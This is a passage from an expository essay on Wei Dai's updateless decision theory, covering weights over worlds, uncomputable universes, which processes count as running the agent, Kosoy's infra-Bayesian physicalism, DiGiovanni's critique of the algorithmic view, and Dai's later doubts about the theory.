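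A commenter on the same post offered a defence that needs no impossible world. In it, an agent O knows that a digit is odd, a hypothetical agent E knows that it is even, and an agent U doesn't know which it is. U has to take E's interests seriously because, for all U can tell, E's situation is the true one. O has reason to cooperate with U, so O should give E some consideration through U, even though O knows that E's situation is impossible. It is still unclear why O should honour an arrangement with U, who did not know what O now knows. If U is O's earlier self, the answer seems to be that O would have committed itself, but the critic has already rejected that answer.

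So UDT reaches its verdict in the mugging without assuming an ensemble, and believing in one is not enough to make an ordinary selfish person accept that verdict. But someone who cares about other people and believes that both outcomes happen can see paying as a way to benefit somebody, rather than as an obscure loyalty to a lost bet.

### Weights, samples and uncomputable worlds

UDT has no objective measure over universes, but someone must supply weights before its sums can be calculated. In 2001 Dai was willing to call a measure arbitrary, and he told Finney that people with unusual weights do well in the universes they care about. By 2023 he was less content with this. In the comments on his post, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy described her own theory of agents, which also requires a prior. Dai replied that he would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior turned out to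 be subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy answered that it clearly was subjective. Much as Dai had in 2001, she argued that agents with a given prior tend to flourish in universes drawn from that prior, and that no prior is superior in all universes.

The theory also drops the random draw from a reference class, since S doesn't try to determine which of its instances it is, as the driver's case illustrates. It leaves open how to value the people S's choice affects. Dai (2023) wrote that treating approaches to anthropic reasoning as preferences "seems to sidestep the problem", and asked whether this was right and where the preferences should come from. When a reader asked why it might be wrong, he said he knew of no good reason, but that it could make a full solution harder to find, because "we don't have a great track record of solving ethical problems".

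The formula uses programs only for convenience. Dai notes in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that one can treat the universe more generally as a mathematical object with S embedded in it, and can extend the argument to universes that no program computes. This answers his own objection to UDASSA about the aliens who sell boxes that solve the halting problem. Suppose the builders give a billionth of the total weight to worlds in which the boxes work and the rest to worlds in which the boxes guess "yes" or "no" at random. A guessing box gives 100 correct answers in a row in about one case in 10^30. S's output after seeing 100 correct answers matters only in worlds where it sees them. Among those, the worlds with working boxes have about 10^21 times the weight of the worlds with guessing boxes, so S buys the box unless the price is enormous compared with the benefit.

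S is still a program, so it cannot calculate what the box will answer and has to rely on its mathematical intuition to judge how much having such a box is worth. The utility function in the Level IV example is defined over sentences of set theory, so it leaves out any structure that cannot be described as a set. Dai raised this worry about his set-theoretic measure in 2007. The 2009 post does not address it, although its general formula does not depend on set theory.

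### What depends on the agent's output?

The assumption that one's instances have a location in each world is the only one that had to be rebuilt for UDT. Dai's 2006 procedure looked for structures that contain the agent, so it missed predictors that reason about the agent without running it. Searching for locations can also turn up irrelevant ones. A program that counts up from 1 forever will eventually print a complete record of S receiving X and returning "give $100", and another of S refusing. But it prints the same numbers whatever S returns, so S can ignore it.

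Logical dependence gives the right answer in both cases, and Dai could describe it exactly for programs. But physical worlds do not have labelled subroutines. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an agent that is part of its environment has no well-defined input or output channels. Someone has to decide which physical events count as X arriving and which count as an answer before S can determine what depends on its answer to X.

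A loose rule for deciding which processes count as running S would fail badly. For any given computation, some selection of the molecular collisions in Finney's vat of water matches it, so one could describe the vat as running S and paying Omega, or as running S and refusing. The water would move the same way in either case. Excluding the vat requires a criterion that separates processes whose course depends on what S returns from those that can merely be described in terms of S.

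The criterion for what counts as a call to S matters most if every computation is realised somewhere. An agent with one world on its list needs only a rough idea of where its decisions take effect. A complete ensemble contains a world program that gives $10,000 to agents who pay and another that takes $10,000 from them, and both call S. Every output is best in some worlds and worst in others, so the choice depends on the criterion and on how much weight each kind of world has. A small change in the criterion could add or remove infinitely many worlds.

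Kosoy has tried to define formally which computations a universe runs. Her theory, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, has an odd side effect that she calls the monotonicity principle. Roughly, an agent must consider a universe at least as good if it runs more computations. The destruction of the universe is then always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, even if everyone in it suffers. In her exchange with Dai, Kosoy considered this a serious obstacle to applying the theory to humans. One solution she listed was to accept that experiences worse than death do not matter, which she did not like at all.

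Others think the search for a criterion starts from a mistaken assumption. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni asked why many people on LessWrong were so confident that an agent should regard itself as an algorithm. He found it more plausible that algorithms are abstractions we use to represent physical processes. He would instead ask what you expect to happen, given that your brain goes through the process you call "deciding to do X". On this view, you can still cooperate with an exact copy of yourself, because your decision is evidence about the copy's. But the argument for caring about worlds in which nothing physical corresponds to you is much less appealing.

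Dai replied that he had assumed the algorithmic view because it seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. An AI that knows its source code S can define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows from the statement "S outputs X". He did not see how to do this for a physical object, since even a superintelligence could not know every detail of itself. DiGiovanni answered that "decision" may just be a vague concept that we still have to reason with. Dai conceded that humans do not know their own source code either, which made him somewhat suspicious of the algorithmic view. He added that Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis had strongly influenced him, and still did. UDT's formula doesn't require that hypothesis, but it makes the algorithmic view look natural, because in Tegmark's ensemble an agent's physical body is a mathematical object too.

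### Dai's doubts

Dai's 2023 post lists open problems, and its tone is very different from the 2009 post's. He wrote that he could no longer tell whether the theory was "even on the right track". In the early days, when nobody knew the remaining problems would stay open for so long, the theory had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once: Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a copy, and anthropic reasoning, which he called his original reason for thinking in this direction.

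The list includes indexical values, the source of anthropic preferences, the lack of human source code, and problems that arise when updateless agents deal with one another. If committing early is an advantage, agents may rush to commit before they have thought things through, and Dai saw no clear way to avoid this when agents refuse to update on their own reasoning. He also did not know whether an agent should evaluate an output by supposing that it returns that output or by treating the fact that it does so as evidence. In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations*, he explained that he had declined to co-author the paper on functional decision theory partly because it relied on the first method, which he thought might be unnecessary.

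Kosoy read Dai's post as saying that UDT might have been the wrong turn entirely. Dai said this was a bit stronger than he would put it, "but basically yes". Kosoy thought that none of the old formalisations is right but that the intuition behind them is largely justified, and that her recent work had strengthened the case for that intuition. Dai was reluctant to change his mind on the basis of work at such an early stage. He admitted that his habit of doubting new ideas had once failed him badly, when he paid little attention to a message about Bitcoin from its inventor.

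By then Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical problems get solved. In November 2025 he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to make clear to other people. It lists both UDASSA and UDT under problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas.
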